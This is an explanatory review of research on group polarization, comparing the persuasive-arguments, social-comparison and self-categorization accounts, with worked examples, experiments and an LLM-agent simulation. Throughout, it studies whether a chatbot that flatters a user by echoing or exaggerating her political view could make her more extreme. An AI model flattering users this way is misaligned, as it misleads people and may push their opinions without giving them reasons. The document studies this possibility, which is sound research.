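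These results are mostly correlations. The first could arise because people who already favour the risky option write down more arguments for it to justify themselves, in which case the preference produces the arguments. Experiments in which researchers decide who gets which arguments avoid this problem.

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, ran an experiment of that kind after building a computer model of the persuasive-arguments account. Each simulated person holds a fixed number of arguments, each worth +1 if it is in favour and −1 if it is against, and the person's opinion is the average of these values. Someone with six arguments in favour has an opinion of +1, while someone with three on each side has an opinion of 0. People meet in pairs and are more likely to meet others with similar opinions (homophily). At each meeting, one person hears a random argument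 from the other. If it is new to them, they adopt it and forget the argument they have gone longest without hearing.

In one simulation, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 simulated people five arguments on each side, drawn at random from a pool of 60. Everyone started with an opinion of 0 but held different arguments. After about 30,000 meetings, the population had split almost entirely into two camps of about equal size, at −1 and +1. Small chance differences grew as people met others who leaned the same way and picked up more arguments for that side. The split required strong homophily, the tendency to interact with people who hold similar opinions, and the simulated groups reached consensus when homophily was weak.

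In the simulation, two people who hold the same opinion can still shift each other's views if they hold it for different reasons, but not if they have the same arguments. A friend who agrees with Dana will often have a reason or two of their own, whereas an echoing reply gives her only arguments she already has.

Under the forgetting rule, an echo can have a delayed effect. Suppose Dana can keep only three arguments in mind. She heard the one about rent longest ago, then the worry about small shops, and the one about local spending most recently. If a reply repeats the rent argument, her opinion stays at +0.33, but the worry about small shops becomes the next thing she will forget. When she later hears the argument about staff turnover, she drops that worry, and her opinion rises to +1. Without the echo, she would have dropped the rent argument and stayed at +0.33. A bare "you're absolutely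 right" would not have this effect, because it repeats no argument.

This follows from the model's rules, but Mäs and Flache did not test it. It means that a study could miss an effect if Dana is questioned right after the reply and the effect appears only after she reads something else.

In their experiment, Mäs and Flache asked groups of eight people where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns, A and B. They invented the issue so that they could control which arguments each person knew. Half the participants received two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half received the reverse. Participants rated the best location from −50 (town A) to +50 (town B), then interacted by computer with each of the others in turn. The first three partners leaned the same way as the participant, and the last four leaned the other way.

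In some groups, participants saw only their partner's opinion, in others they saw only an argument their partner had chosen to send, and in the rest they saw both. Participants could always look back at every argument they had received, so forgetting had no effect. Those who leaned the same way had all received the same argument for the other side, so none of a participant's first three partners could send them a new opposing argument.

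During these first three interactions, groups that exchanged arguments split further apart. The measure of the split, based on the distances between members' ratings, rose by 1.71 per interaction when participants saw only arguments and by 1.91 when they saw both arguments and opinions. It fell by 0.21 when they saw only opinions, but this change was not statistically significant. Adding opinions to arguments also made no significant difference.

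The opinion-only groups are the closest test of a reply that agrees without adding arguments. Participants learned that someone else leaned the same way, received no reasons, and did not become more extreme. But their partners did not praise them or tell them they were right. The participants were also unlikely to care much about an imaginary leisure centre, while many people who post about politics care a lot about the issues and how they appear to their own side.

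The experiment was also small. Mäs and Flache excluded six of their 18 groups because too many participants did not start with the leaning their arguments were meant to give them. This left four groups of eight people in each condition, too few to rule out a modest effect of seeing opinions without arguments.

When participants moved on to partners who leaned the other way, opinions converged again in all three kinds of group. The change was larger when they exchanged arguments (2.75 and 2.74 per interaction) than when they saw only opinions (1.01). This also fits the persuasive-arguments account, because most of the other side's arguments were new to them. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* similarly reports that opposing subgroups moved towards each other after discussion, and moved less on more popular topics. People have probably already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

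Some evidence also comes from real political issues. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied a deliberative event with nationally representative participants and recorded who said what to whom and how well they argued for it. Well-justified arguments consistently predicted opinion change when people made them in direct exchanges. Westwood did not assign the arguments at random, so others may have given better arguments to people who were already open to a view. Sia and Jaidka (2022) cite three online experiments by Guess and Coppock in which new information moved people's views, on average, in the direction it supported. Dana's echoing reply is direct, but it contains no new justification or information.

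### Could an echo still change someone's view?

If experiments found that echoing replies make posters more extreme, a defender of the persuasive-arguments account would have to show that arguments were still involved. This could happen in a few ways, and researchers could test for each.

The reply might express an old argument better. Dana may have only a vague sense that rents are too high, and a chatbot could turn that into a clear point about how much a full-time shop worker has left after paying rent. If the weight of that argument rose from 1 to 1.5, her total would rise from +1 to +1.5 without any new argument. The basic formula allows for this, but Mäs and Flache's model does not, because all its arguments have the same weight.

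Some evidence suggests that wording matters. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes O'Keefe's review of 17 studies, which found that messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion explicitly. The correlation was about 0.10, so stating the conclusion accounted for about 1% of the variation in persuasion. The effect might be even smaller for Dana, since she had stated the conclusion herself before the chatbot replied. In a study closer to her case, Brauer and colleagues found that repeating a view in discussion made people more extreme when members reused one another's arguments. One possible explanation is that hearing your own point in someone else's words makes it clearer, but there are others.

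If clearer wording causes the shift in views, a neutral summary that states Dana's argument well should move her as much as a reply that also says she is right. The shift should be largest for people whose posts were muddled, and it should disappear when the reply repeats the poster's own words.

The reply might also make Dana think. She reads that someone agrees with her, goes back over the issue, and comes up with staff turnover on her own. Her total rises to +2, as it would if the reply had mentioned turnover. Since the account holds that the pool leans her way, most of the arguments she finds should support her.

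Agreement might also suggest that the other person has reasons they have not given. *What do differences between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice?* reports an experiment suggesting that people admire extreme choices because they assume the people who make them have persuasive reasons. If a stranger replies that $18 is not nearly enough, Dana might therefore wonder what he knows. She would have less to wonder about if the reply only matched her position, so this explanation works better for replies that go further than the post. Even then, she has to think of the reasons herself, and she may instead think of a second problem with the policy, which would bring her total down to 0.

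Researchers could test this by asking posters to list their arguments before and after the reply. Only people who list new arguments for their own side afterwards should have become more extreme. A demanding task straight after the reply should reduce or remove the effect, because it leaves people no time to think.

The simplest explanation would be that the replies did add arguments. A chatbot may include a new reason in a sentence that looks like plain agreement, such as "you're right, and it would help the shops keep their staff". Wang and colleagues did not count the arguments in the replies on r/politics, so some of those replies may have done this.

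Researchers who count arguments can still miss some new ones. Proietti's model treats arguments as a network in which one can support or attack another, and a person may know two arguments without having noticed how they are connected. Dana believes that better-paid workers would spend more in local shops, but she worries that small shops could not afford the wage rise. A reply might point out that the extra spending would help those shops pay for it. Researchers would count nothing new because she already had both ideas, but the link between them could cancel her worry and move her from +1 to +2.

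To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare replies that contain new arguments or links with replies that don't. They would need to ask each poster beforehand what they already think, in order to judge what is new. If the explanation is right, replies without new material should not shift posters' views, however warmly they agree. New material should also shift views without the agreement, so a neutral reply that mentions staff turnover should move Dana about as far as a flattering one that mentions it.

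## How does social comparison polarize a group, and what does it predict for a reply that only agrees?

A reply that only agrees with Dana gives her no new argument, but it shows her someone else's position. In the social-comparison account, learning other people's positions can be enough to make someone's views more extreme, so the account might explain an effect that the persuasive-arguments account rules out. But psychologists have used "social comparison" for several different ideas, and only some of them require a reply to go further than Dana's own view to shift it.

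Festinger (1954), in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*, proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. They use a physical test if there is one. For example, someone who wonders whether it is freezing outside can put out a dish of water and see whether it freezes. No such test can show whether the minimum wage should be $18, so people compare their opinion with other people's. They prefer to compare themselves with people fairly similar to them, because a very different person's opinion gives them little basis for judging their own.

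This theory predicts that people's opinions will converge, not become more extreme. Suls and Miller (1977), in *Social Comparison Processes*, explain that people who differ moderately from those around them either change their own view or try to change the others'. Festinger thought that people always want to be slightly better than their peers in ability, but that this upward drive is "largely absent in opinions". Once two people agree, they have no reason to keep comparing their opinions, whereas two equally fast runners still want to beat each other.

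When the five neighbours discussed closing their street, their average rose from +1 to +1.6. If they had only wanted to agree, they could all have settled on +1, so something else must have moved them towards one end of the scale.

Later psychologists explained this pull by treating some opinions more like abilities. If a group admires a position, holding it firmly is a way to be a good member. Forsyth (2000), in *Social Comparison and Influence in Groups*, quotes the psychologist Roger Brown's remark that to be virtuous is to be "different from the mean—in the right direction ...".

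*Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) lists four assumptions that the comparison explanations share. The first is that seeing other people's choices is enough to cause a shift. The other three are that people want to equal or exceed the average member in the direction the group values, that they wrongly believe they already do, and that they adjust when they see the others' choices and discover their mistake.

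The third assumption has a good deal of support. Hale cites 14 studies in which people gave their own answer to a dilemma, guessed the average person's answer and named the answer they thought ideal. Their own answers were typically more extreme than their guesses about others and less extreme than their ideal answers. But this pattern appeared only when people gave their own answer first, so the order of the questions may partly explain it.

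### Three versions of the account

Suppose Dana rates the $18 minimum wage at +2 on the scale from −3 to +3. She considers five regular users of the forum her peers and believes they are all at +1. The position she admires most is +3. She might then learn that one of the five is actually at +3, or get a reply that matches her own +2.

In the one-upmanship version, Dana wants to be further in the valued direction than her peers, and she thinks she is. If a peer turns out to be at +3, she is behind and can catch up by moving towards +3. If a peer turns out to be at +2, the same as her, she has little or no reason to move, because nobody is ahead of her. She would have a reason only if she concluded that everyone was at +2, which would make her merely average.

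In *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On*, Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018) found that people who could compare themselves with someone better or worse off strongly preferred the person better off, unless they felt threatened. But the reactions they reviewed, such as changes in self-evaluation and mood, are different from changes in political opinion. Dana also does not choose who replies to her.

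The mistaken-norm version starts from pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the group thinks. Dana would like to say +3, but she believes her peers are at +1 and does not want to look like a crank, so she compromises. If she gives equal weight to her ideal and to her peers, the view she states is

stated view = (her ideal + what she thinks her peers average) / 2

which is (3 + 1) / 2 = +2. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the formula shows what a matching reply could do. If it convinces Dana that her peers are generally at +2, she will now say (3 + 2) / 2 = +2.5. If she takes it as the view of one peer out of five, her estimate of the average rises only to +1.2, and she will say +2.1. If she thinks the reply tells her nothing about her peers, she will stay at +2.

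A peer at +3, counted as one of five, would raise Dana's estimate to +1.4 and her stated view to +2.2. A reply that matches her own view can therefore move her more, if it seems to represent what everyone thinks, than an extreme reply that represents only its author's view.

In the role-model version, which Forsyth attributes to Dean Pruitt, a single member with a more extreme view frees the others to express views they had been holding back. Even if Dana is right that her peers average about +1, hearing one of them openly take a +3 position shows her that someone can go that far, and she feels free to do so too. A reply at +2 cannot have this effect, because it goes no further than she already has.

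The table shows the view Dana would state under each version.

| Version | One peer is at +3 | Reply at +2, taken as one peer's view | Reply at +2, taken as a sign that all five are at +2 | Reply at +2 that tells her nothing about her peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-upmanship | Up to +3 | +2 | Slightly above +2 | +2 |
| Mistaken norm | +2.2 | +2.1 | +2.5 | +2 |
| Role model | Up to +3 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

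A chatbot that flatters Dana by exaggerating her view might have more effect than one that matches it. If it replies that $18 is far too low and the minimum should be $25, its position is more extreme than hers. She could then try to catch up with it or take it as a model, even if the reply contains no argument. Researchers studying the effect of agreement would need to separate replies that match a post from replies that go beyond it.

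The versions also differ on whether Dana's beliefs change. In the mistaken-norm version, her ideal was +3 all along, and the reply changes only what she is willing to say. Her posts would become more extreme, but if asked privately, she would give the same ideal before and after the reply. According to Simply Psychology, people who learn that others are more extreme may either reveal their true views or adopt the more extreme ones.

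### Misjudging what other people think

The mistaken-norm version requires people to misjudge their own group's views, which they sometimes do in politics. In the 1930s, Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, where the faculty and older students were mostly liberal. According to Forsyth, 34% of first-year students were conservative, but first-year students guessed that 52% of their class were. They also guessed that 39% of the faculty were conservative, when only 10% were.

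Students at Bennington did become more liberal. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, compared with 15% of juniors and seniors. But this is weak evidence for the mistaken-norm version, because many of the students arrived with conservative views and adopted those of a new majority, whereas in group polarization a group moves further in the direction it already leaned. They also spent years hearing liberal arguments.

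A false impression of the group can also change people. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) studied a campus where most students privately disapproved of drinking too much but thought that campus norms encouraged it. Forsyth reports that the men gradually adopted the norm they had imagined and drank more the longer they stayed, while the women distanced themselves from the university.

If the same thing happens with political opinions, agreeing replies could have an effect without reflecting real support. Twenty chatbot-written comments could convince Dana that the forum is full of people who want an $18 minimum wage, and the mistaken-norm version predicts that she would then speak more boldly. But people may also back away from a group whose norm they dislike, as the women did.

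### Seeing people's positions without their reasons

Researchers have tested whether comparison alone can polarize people by showing them what others chose but not why. Hale describes one such experiment, in which Myers, Bach and Schreiber (1974) used dilemmas like Stoner's. A control group answered them alone. Other participants received three dilemmas, each with the distribution of the control group's answers. They gave more polarized answers than the control group, although nobody had given them an argument.

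Myers (1978) found that people who saw other people's answers became bolder on risky dilemmas and more cautious on cautious ones. In one risky dilemma from this line of research, where people tend to favour taking the chance, a writer of cheap westerns could risk her time on a serious novel. People tend to favour caution in another, where a father with no savings is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares.

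These participants went beyond the average answer, whereas conformity alone would have moved them only as far as that average. The finding is some of the best evidence that people can become more extreme just from learning where others stand.

The effect of social comparison seems to have a limit, however. Hale describes a 1977 experiment in which Myers showed a new group the answers of people who had already shifted. If people always try to outdo the average they see, the new group should have become more extreme than the people who gave those answers. It was more extreme than the control group, but no more extreme than the group whose answers it had seen. On this evidence, one round of comparison does not lead to endless escalation. But the experiment used new people at each stage, so it does not show what happens to one person who receives agreement repeatedly.

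### What if people have already stated their view?

The participants in these experiments saw what others had chosen before committing themselves to an answer. Other researchers asked people to answer both before and after seeing others' answers. Hale cites four such studies that found no significant shift, and others that found shifts roughly half as large as those after a discussion. When people had not answered beforehand, the shifts were about as large as those after a discussion.

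Helmut Lamm and David Myers (1978) suggested that stating a position acts as a public commitment. People don't want to appear to change their minds without a reason. A list of other people's choices doesn't give them one, but after a discussion they can say that somebody made a good point.

Dana has just stated her view in public, so her situation is closer to that of the participants who answered first, and an echo might move her only a little. Marcus is also committed once he has posted a reply under his own name. Readers who have not yet commented are most like the participants in Myers's experiments. If social comparison does make people on a forum more extreme, an echo might affect these readers most, and a study that followed only the original posters would miss that effect.

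Someone who has committed to a position might still become more extreme on the same side. Dana could find it easier to go from +2 to +3 than to admit she was wrong and go to 0. The experiments suggest that commitment reduces even shifts in the valued direction, but they mostly used hypothetical dilemmas, and people might behave differently on an issue they care about.

### Does the direction have to matter?

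Two further experiments looked at what makes a comparison effective. Robert Baron and Gard Roper (1976) used an illusion that Muzafer Sherif made famous in the 1930s. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move, and people disagree about how far. When Sherif's participants gave their estimates together, the estimates converged. Those who had seen the light move 8 to 10 inches lowered theirs, and those who had seen almost no movement raised theirs.

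Baron and Roper told people that large estimates of how far a dot moved were a sign of intelligence. People who then heard one another's estimates reported more movement than people who answered privately. The persuasive-arguments account does not easily explain this difference, because it is hard to think of a persuasive argument about how far a dot moved. But the participants may have been exaggerating to look clever, so their reports may have changed more than their perceptions.

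Together, the two experiments suggest that people converge when neither direction carries prestige and polarize when one does. This could also explain why Mäs and Flache's participants did not become more extreme when they saw only opinions, since neither town carried prestige.

George Goethals and Mark Zanna (1979) tested whether social comparison also depends on knowing something about the other people. Some participants exchanged only their choices on risky dilemmas, while others also learned how the rest of the group rated themselves on qualities such as talent and creativity. Participants who had this extra information shifted about as much as people did after a discussion, while choices alone had less effect.

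That result fits a part of Festinger's theory that Suls and Miller say researchers often overlook. People look for someone who ought to share their opinion because that person is similar in ways that bear on the issue, not just someone who happens to share it. Dana might learn more from another tenant who works in a shop than from a wealthy landlord in another country.

Other people's answers may also matter more when the question is unclear. In an experiment without discussion, Hale varied how ambiguous the dilemmas were and what people learned about others' answers, and found that those answers had more influence when the dilemma was more ambiguous. Dana has a definite opinion about the minimum wage, so she might rely on other people less than someone who has never thought about it.

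### How well the evidence fits a single reply

If surprise about the group drives the shift, people who misjudge their group the most should move the most. The evidence for this is mixed. Hale cites two correlational studies that found no such relationship. Clark, Crockett and Archer (1971) grouped people by the gap between their own answer and their guess about others' answers, and found larger shifts towards risk where the gap was larger. Lamm and colleagues found no such effect in a similar experiment, but in a later one they found larger shifts among people whose own answers were further from the answer they considered ideal.

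This last result suggests that people are drawn towards a position they admire and also want to stay ahead of the average. It fits Dana's compromise in the mistaken-norm version quite well, though a role model could also help people move towards an ideal they already held.

The experiments on seeing other people's positions cannot show which version is right, because a set of answers contains several kinds of information. Suppose Dana sees the ratings of ten forum users, which range from 0 to +3 and average +2. She learns that the average is higher than she thought, that some people hold a stronger view than she does, and that at least one person is willing to say +3. Any of these facts could shift her view. A single reply at +2 tells her, at most, that the average is higher than she thought.

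Even a large shift in Myers's experiments would not show that one matching reply has an effect. A better test would expose some people to a peer who matches their view and others to a peer who goes further, and vary whether they see one such peer or many. It would also measure their private views, in case only their public statements change.

### What the account requires

For a reply to polarize Dana by social comparison, the evidence and the theory together suggest four conditions:

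- The reply has to come from someone she considers comparable. *Self, Culture and Social Comparisons* gives the example of a professional athlete, who is far more likely to measure her performance against other professionals than against an amateur. On the minimum wage, a comparable person might be someone with a similar job, similar rent or similar politics.
- The reply has to express a position of that person's own. If Dana knows that someone agrees with everybody, "you're absolutely right" tells her nothing about where that person stands.
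- One direction has to be valued. Dana must think that strong support for the wage rise is admirable, or that the people whose respect she wants think so. Otherwise, comparison should lead her to converge on her peers' view, which could mean moving from +2 towards +1.
- The reply has to surprise her about where others stand. If she already thought her peers were at +2, a matching reply only confirms it. It might make her more certain, but the account gives her no reason to become more extreme.

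The role-model version requires only that Dana be surprised to find someone as far out as +3. Unlike in the mistaken-norm version, she can already know the exact average.

Whether the four conditions hold depends on how Dana sees the reply. If Marcus posts a chatbot's words as his own, she could think all four are met even though he does not share her view. If the reply comes from a labelled chatbot, it is an open question whether she would see it as comparable, as having a position of its own, or as a sign of what other people think.

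Researchers could find out by asking posters where they think their peers stand, before and after the reply. If posters become more extreme but their estimates of their peers do not change, the mistaken-norm version cannot explain the shift. If their estimates become more extreme after a chatbot's reply, that would mean they treat a machine's agreement as evidence of what other people think.

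## Which account did better in experiments on human groups?

The persuasive-arguments account did better than the social-comparison account in most experiments that compared the two, but comparison still seems to play a part, and some later results fit neither account. The two influences are hard to test separately because an ordinary discussion involves both. When Omar tells Dana that better-paid staff stay longer, she hears a new argument and also learns that Omar supports the wage rise.

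### Arguments without positions, and positions without arguments

In 1973, Burnstein and Vinokur separated the two accounts by varying whether people argued sincerely about dilemmas like Stoner's. In some groups, members argued for the choices they had really made, but nobody knew whether the others were sincere. In other groups, everyone argued against their own choice and knew that the rest were doing the same, so listeners could work out where each speaker stood but heard only arguments the speaker did not believe. The usual shift appeared in the first kind of group but not in the second.

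This favours the persuasive-arguments account, but the second kind of group still heard arguments. If people who prefer a risky option argue for caution, their arguments could cancel out any effect of learning that everyone prefers risk.

In Myers's experiments, people shifted after seeing only other people's answers, and Burnstein and Vinokur had to explain this too. They proposed that people who see a surprising answer try to think of reasons for it, and so persuade themselves. In 1975, they showed participants what others had chosen on a dilemma, then asked some to write arguments about that dilemma and others to write about a different one. A third group wrote about the dilemma without seeing anyone's choice. Only the people who had seen the choices and written about the same dilemma shifted. On this evidence, a reply that tells Dana where someone else stands on an issue should have little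 effect if she has no chance to think about the issue.

They also questioned the evidence that people believe they are ahead of the average. *What do differences between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice?* reports experiments with 122 students, who were less certain about other people's choices than about their own. This suggests a simpler reason why people guess that others would make milder choices.

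Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that this work showed that arguments matter but did not rule out comparison. For example, Dana might want to match a bolder peer but need a respectable reason to change her answer. Taking away the reasons would stop the shift even if comparison were driving it, so the 1973 and 1975 results are compatible with their view.

Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. The groups with uncertain positions support the claim that it isn't necessary, and the people who wrote about a different dilemma support the claim that it isn't sufficient. Burnstein and Vinokur also speculated about how their account could cover settings with little to argue about, which would include Baron and Roper's moving dot. But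 unless researchers check whether people silently thought of their own arguments, the extended account could explain any shift after bare agreement by saying that they did.

### Groups split between two sides

When everyone in a group leans the same way, both accounts predict that the group will shift further in that direction. Vinokur and Burnstein therefore put people from two opposing sides into the same group, where they expected the accounts to make opposite predictions.

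Suppose three tenants rate the $18 minimum wage at +2 and three shop owners rate it at −1. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, each side should become more extreme, perhaps moving to +2.5 and −1.5, which would widen the gap from 3 points to 4. If arguments cause the shift, the gap should shrink, because each side would hear many unfamiliar arguments from the other.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The gap between the two sides shrank sharply. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was much smaller. Both can happen at once because polarization is a shift in the whole group's average, which can become more extreme even as the sides move closer together. If the tenants moved to +1.5 and the shop owners to +0.5, the gap would fall from 3 points to 1, while the group's average would rise from +0.5 to +1.

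The result is strong evidence against the idea that people only try to outdo their own side. But social comparison can also predict convergence if the tenants and shop owners see all six people as their peers. Mäs and Flache's opinion-only groups also converged, though less than the groups that exchanged arguments, so arguments may explain much but not all of the depolarization.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Participants receive materials on each issue before discussing it. Sunstein (2000) notes that these groups do not systematically polarize, and attributes this to the setting and its materials. The persuasive-arguments account would predict this if the materials gave people good arguments they would not have heard from their own side. But these polls differ from ordinary discussions in other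 ways, so the materials may not be the only reason.

### What the averages show

Daniel Isenberg reviewed the dispute in 1986, combining 33 independent effects from 21 published articles. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. He concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments usually have the larger effect. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which covers 11 experiments, mostly from West Germany, also found somewhat more support for persuasive arguments.

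These averages come from different experiments, which did not manipulate arguments and comparison equally strongly, so they do not mean that arguments cause 75% of polarization and comparison 44%. A study that gives people six excellent arguments should produce a larger effect than one that shows them a few strangers' answers, even if comparison matters just as much in everyday life.

Some studies also measured the correlation between arguments and shifts across dilemmas instead of across people. Such a study might find that dilemmas with more persuasive arguments for risk produced larger shifts towards risk. Averaging each dilemma's results over many people removes much of the variation between individuals, so the correlation can be high even when arguments predict any one person's shift poorly.

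An average also cannot show what happens when one of the influences is missing. Even if arguments usually have the larger effect, a reply that only echoes the user's view contains no new arguments, so social comparison could be the only influence left.

The balance between the two accounts may also depend on how ambiguous the question is. In Hale's experiment without discussion, ambiguity strengthened the influence of other people's answers. But in a second experiment, groups that discussed the dilemmas shifted their decisions only when ambiguity was low. Members' own choices then moved towards the group's decision, which Hale took as a sign of persuasion.

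The Macmillan textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* cites Isenberg to support its view that both theories have held up over time. However, *Meta-analysis*, a 2024 methods paper, uses the roles of group norms and arguments in polarization as its example of a theoretical question that remains unanswered.

### Self-categorization

In the 1980s, John Turner, Diane Mackie, Michael Hogg and others developed a third explanation, based on self-categorization. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they adopt the views they consider typical of it. They need neither a new argument nor a desire to outdo anyone. Price, Nir and Cappella (2006) explain in *Normative and Informational Influences in Online Political Discussions* that the influence comes from people's own beliefs about how members of their group behave. Reminding people of their membership can therefore change the views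 they express even if nobody pressures them.

This leads to polarization because the most typical view is not always the average one. It also has to distinguish the group from outsiders. Turner expressed this as a ratio:

typicality of a position = average distance from outsiders / average distance from fellow members

Suppose three tenants rate the wage rise at +1, +2 and +3. If they compare themselves with landlords who are all at −3, the tenant at +2 is the most typical. She is 5 points from the landlords and an average of 1 point from the other tenants, so her ratio is 5. The ratio is 4 for the tenant at +3 and about 2.7 for the tenant at +1.

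If the outsiders are instead two moderate shop owners at 0 and +1, the tenant at +3 becomes the most typical. He is on average 2.5 points from the shop owners and 1.5 from the other tenants, a ratio of about 1.67. The ratio for the tenant at +2 falls to 1.5. The tenants have not changed their views or heard any arguments, but the position that best represents them has become more extreme.

Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson tested this idea in 1990 by having people compare themselves with different outside groups on choice dilemmas. They predicted that people would move towards caution when the other group was riskier, and towards risk when it was more cautious. They expected people who faced both a riskier and a more cautious group to stay close to their own group's average. The results broadly supported these predictions.

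Neither older account easily explains this pattern. The arguments for and against a risky choice are the same whichever outside group people have in mind. If their culture simply admires risk, they should move towards risk in every case.

An earlier experiment by Mackie and Joel Cooper (1984) is closer to a reply from an unknown source. Students listened to a recorded discussion about standardized tests for university entrance. Some believed the speakers belonged to a group the students were about to join, and others believed the speakers belonged to a rival group. The recording moved students' attitudes much more when they thought it came from their own group. A strict persuasive-arguments account would predict equal shifts, because both sets of students heard the same arguments. A defender could answer that people give more weight to arguments from their own side, but the group label would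 still explain some of the difference.

### Discussions in text only

Online discussion removes many of the cues people use to judge one another, so it could weaken social comparison. According to self-categorization theory, online discussion could instead strengthen group influence, because people who cannot see one another notice fewer individual differences.

In 1990, Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee had students discuss political topics by computer in groups of three. Some could see one another, while others sat anonymously in separate rooms. The effect of anonymity depended on whether the instructions emphasized the students' shared group membership or their individuality. Students in separate rooms moved furthest towards the group's norm when the instructions emphasized the group, and least when they emphasized individuality.

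*Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* describes two later experiments in which groups polarized more when members could not see one another or were anonymous. These groups also produced more novel arguments and more attempts at one-upmanship. Because persuasive arguments and social comparison had both increased, we cannot tell which caused the greater polarization.

Price and colleagues studied online discussions in which 60 groups of US citizens talked about George W. Bush's and Al Gore's tax plans for about 12 minutes in October 2000. They counted arguments and bare opinions separately. A statement counted as an argument if it gave any reason, such as that Gore's plan would help the middle class. A call to cut taxes with no reason given counted as a bare opinion. Participants privately stated their preferences before and after the discussion.

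People's later views tended to follow the arguments that others in their group had made, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier preferences. But opinions about Bush stated without arguments predicted later views almost as well, with a standardized effect of 0.10, compared with 0.11 for arguments. Opinions about Gore stated without arguments had almost no effect (0.02). Groups that made more arguments for Bush also expressed more support for him without giving arguments, so it is hard to separate the two influences.

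Price and colleagues then added what each participant had said to their analysis. The effects of other people's arguments and opinions shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while participants' own arguments strongly predicted their later views. The researchers concluded that other people's statements had prompted participants to make similar arguments, which then influenced their own opinions. They point out that the persuasive-arguments account does not predict this, since under that account hearing a good argument should be enough to change someone's opinion.

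Price and colleagues thought self-categorization fitted their results better, because people may have been following their group's emerging norms. However, one person's arguments may have reminded others of related points they already knew. Since Price and colleagues did not control what people said, participants may also have argued for a plan because they were already starting to favour it.

If speaking does change people's views, the effect of an echoing reply may depend on whether it ends the conversation or encourages Dana to defend her position at greater length. In the second case, her own writing could influence her.

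### Groups can shift because of who influences whom

Groups can also polarize simply because some members have more influence than others. In *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, Friedkin argues that such inequalities routinely move a group's average. Suppose three people rate a policy at +1, +1 and +2, an average of about +1.33. If they settle on a weighted average that gives the person at +2 a weight of 60% and the others 20% each, they will end at +1.6. The most extreme member might have more influence because she is confident or stubborn, even if the group does not admire extreme positions.

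Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, propose a model in which a majority forms near the extreme end of the group and draws in the rest. The majority forms there because the question people discuss differs slightly from the one they have to decide. Groups can polarize this way even if their extreme members aren't more stubborn or confident than the others.

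Suppose three football fans want to bet $3, $7 and $11 on the same team. The amounts are evenly spaced, but the fans mostly discuss how likely the team is to win the bet. Gabbay and colleagues use this formula for the best wager, w, given the probability of winning, p, and a person's aversion to risk, α:

w = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p))

If α is 0.067, a value they use in an illustration, the wagers of $3, $7 and $11 correspond to probabilities of about 68%, 80% and 86%. The fans who wagered $7 and $11 differ by 6 percentage points, compared with 12 for those who wagered $3 and $7. In the simplest version of the model, the two fans whose judgments are closest form a majority and settle on $9, halfway between their wagers. The third then joins them, so the group ends $2 above its original average of $7.

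To test the model, the researchers had groups of three discuss bets on American football games online. The bets were on whether the favourite would win by more than a margin set by bookmakers. All members of a group had chosen the same side, so the two classic accounts would predict larger bets on either side. But bets increased significantly only in groups that backed the favourite.

Gabbay and colleagues had predicted this difference because fans tend to discuss which team will win, not whether the favourite will beat the margin. People who bet on the underdog may disagree about the winner, since some may expect it to lose narrowly, and this makes an extreme majority less likely. The shifts were also larger when members started further apart, and when all three could communicate with one another instead of through a chain.

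A private exchange between Dana and a chatbot could not work this way, because it takes at least three participants for a majority to outnumber someone. Several agreeing replies in a public thread might, but the groups in the experiment had to decide how much to bet, and people on a forum do not have to reach a decision.

### Simulated groups

Researchers can also build groups from language models and give them one behavioural rule at a time. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a discussion based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's study. Four agents started with ratings of 0, +1, +2 and +3 and discussed a question until they agreed. Each agent then gave its own final rating.

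The researchers compared ordinary discussions with ones in which they added a sentence to every agent's instructions. For persuasive arguments, for example, they told each agent that it found unfamiliar arguments easier to agree with. They ran each comparison in 24 versions, using three language models and different wordings.

Without an added rule, the simulated groups did not polarize. Their average moved by −0.09, slightly towards the middle. The table shows how each rule changed that result and how many times agents spoke in a discussion.

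| Rule added to the agents' instructions | Change in the group's shift | Speaking turns per discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 |
| Persuasive arguments | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Saying what you really think | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Treating the question as one of fact | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Caring about the question | −0.08 | 3.8 |
| Not wanting to hold up the group | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Liu and colleagues considered only the last rule's effect established. That rule, which represents pressure to conform, made groups less extreme. The effect of persuasive arguments was fairly similar in size but less certain. Based on the published figures, its 90% interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.40, so the experiment neither confirms the mechanism nor rules out a fairly large effect. No rule told agents to match or exceed others in a valued direction, so the simulation did not test social comparison.

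The setup also gave persuasive arguments little chance to work. Each discussion had four agents but averaged only 2.5 speaking turns, so at least one agent usually said nothing. All four agents ran on the same language model, so they may also have had few new arguments to offer one another.

Researchers can use simulations like this to test whether a rule is enough to produce an effect among particular agents, and can repeat them many times while changing one detail. They can also use them to find gaps in an explanation. For instance, telling agents to say what they really thought more than doubled the amount of discussion but hardly changed their ratings.

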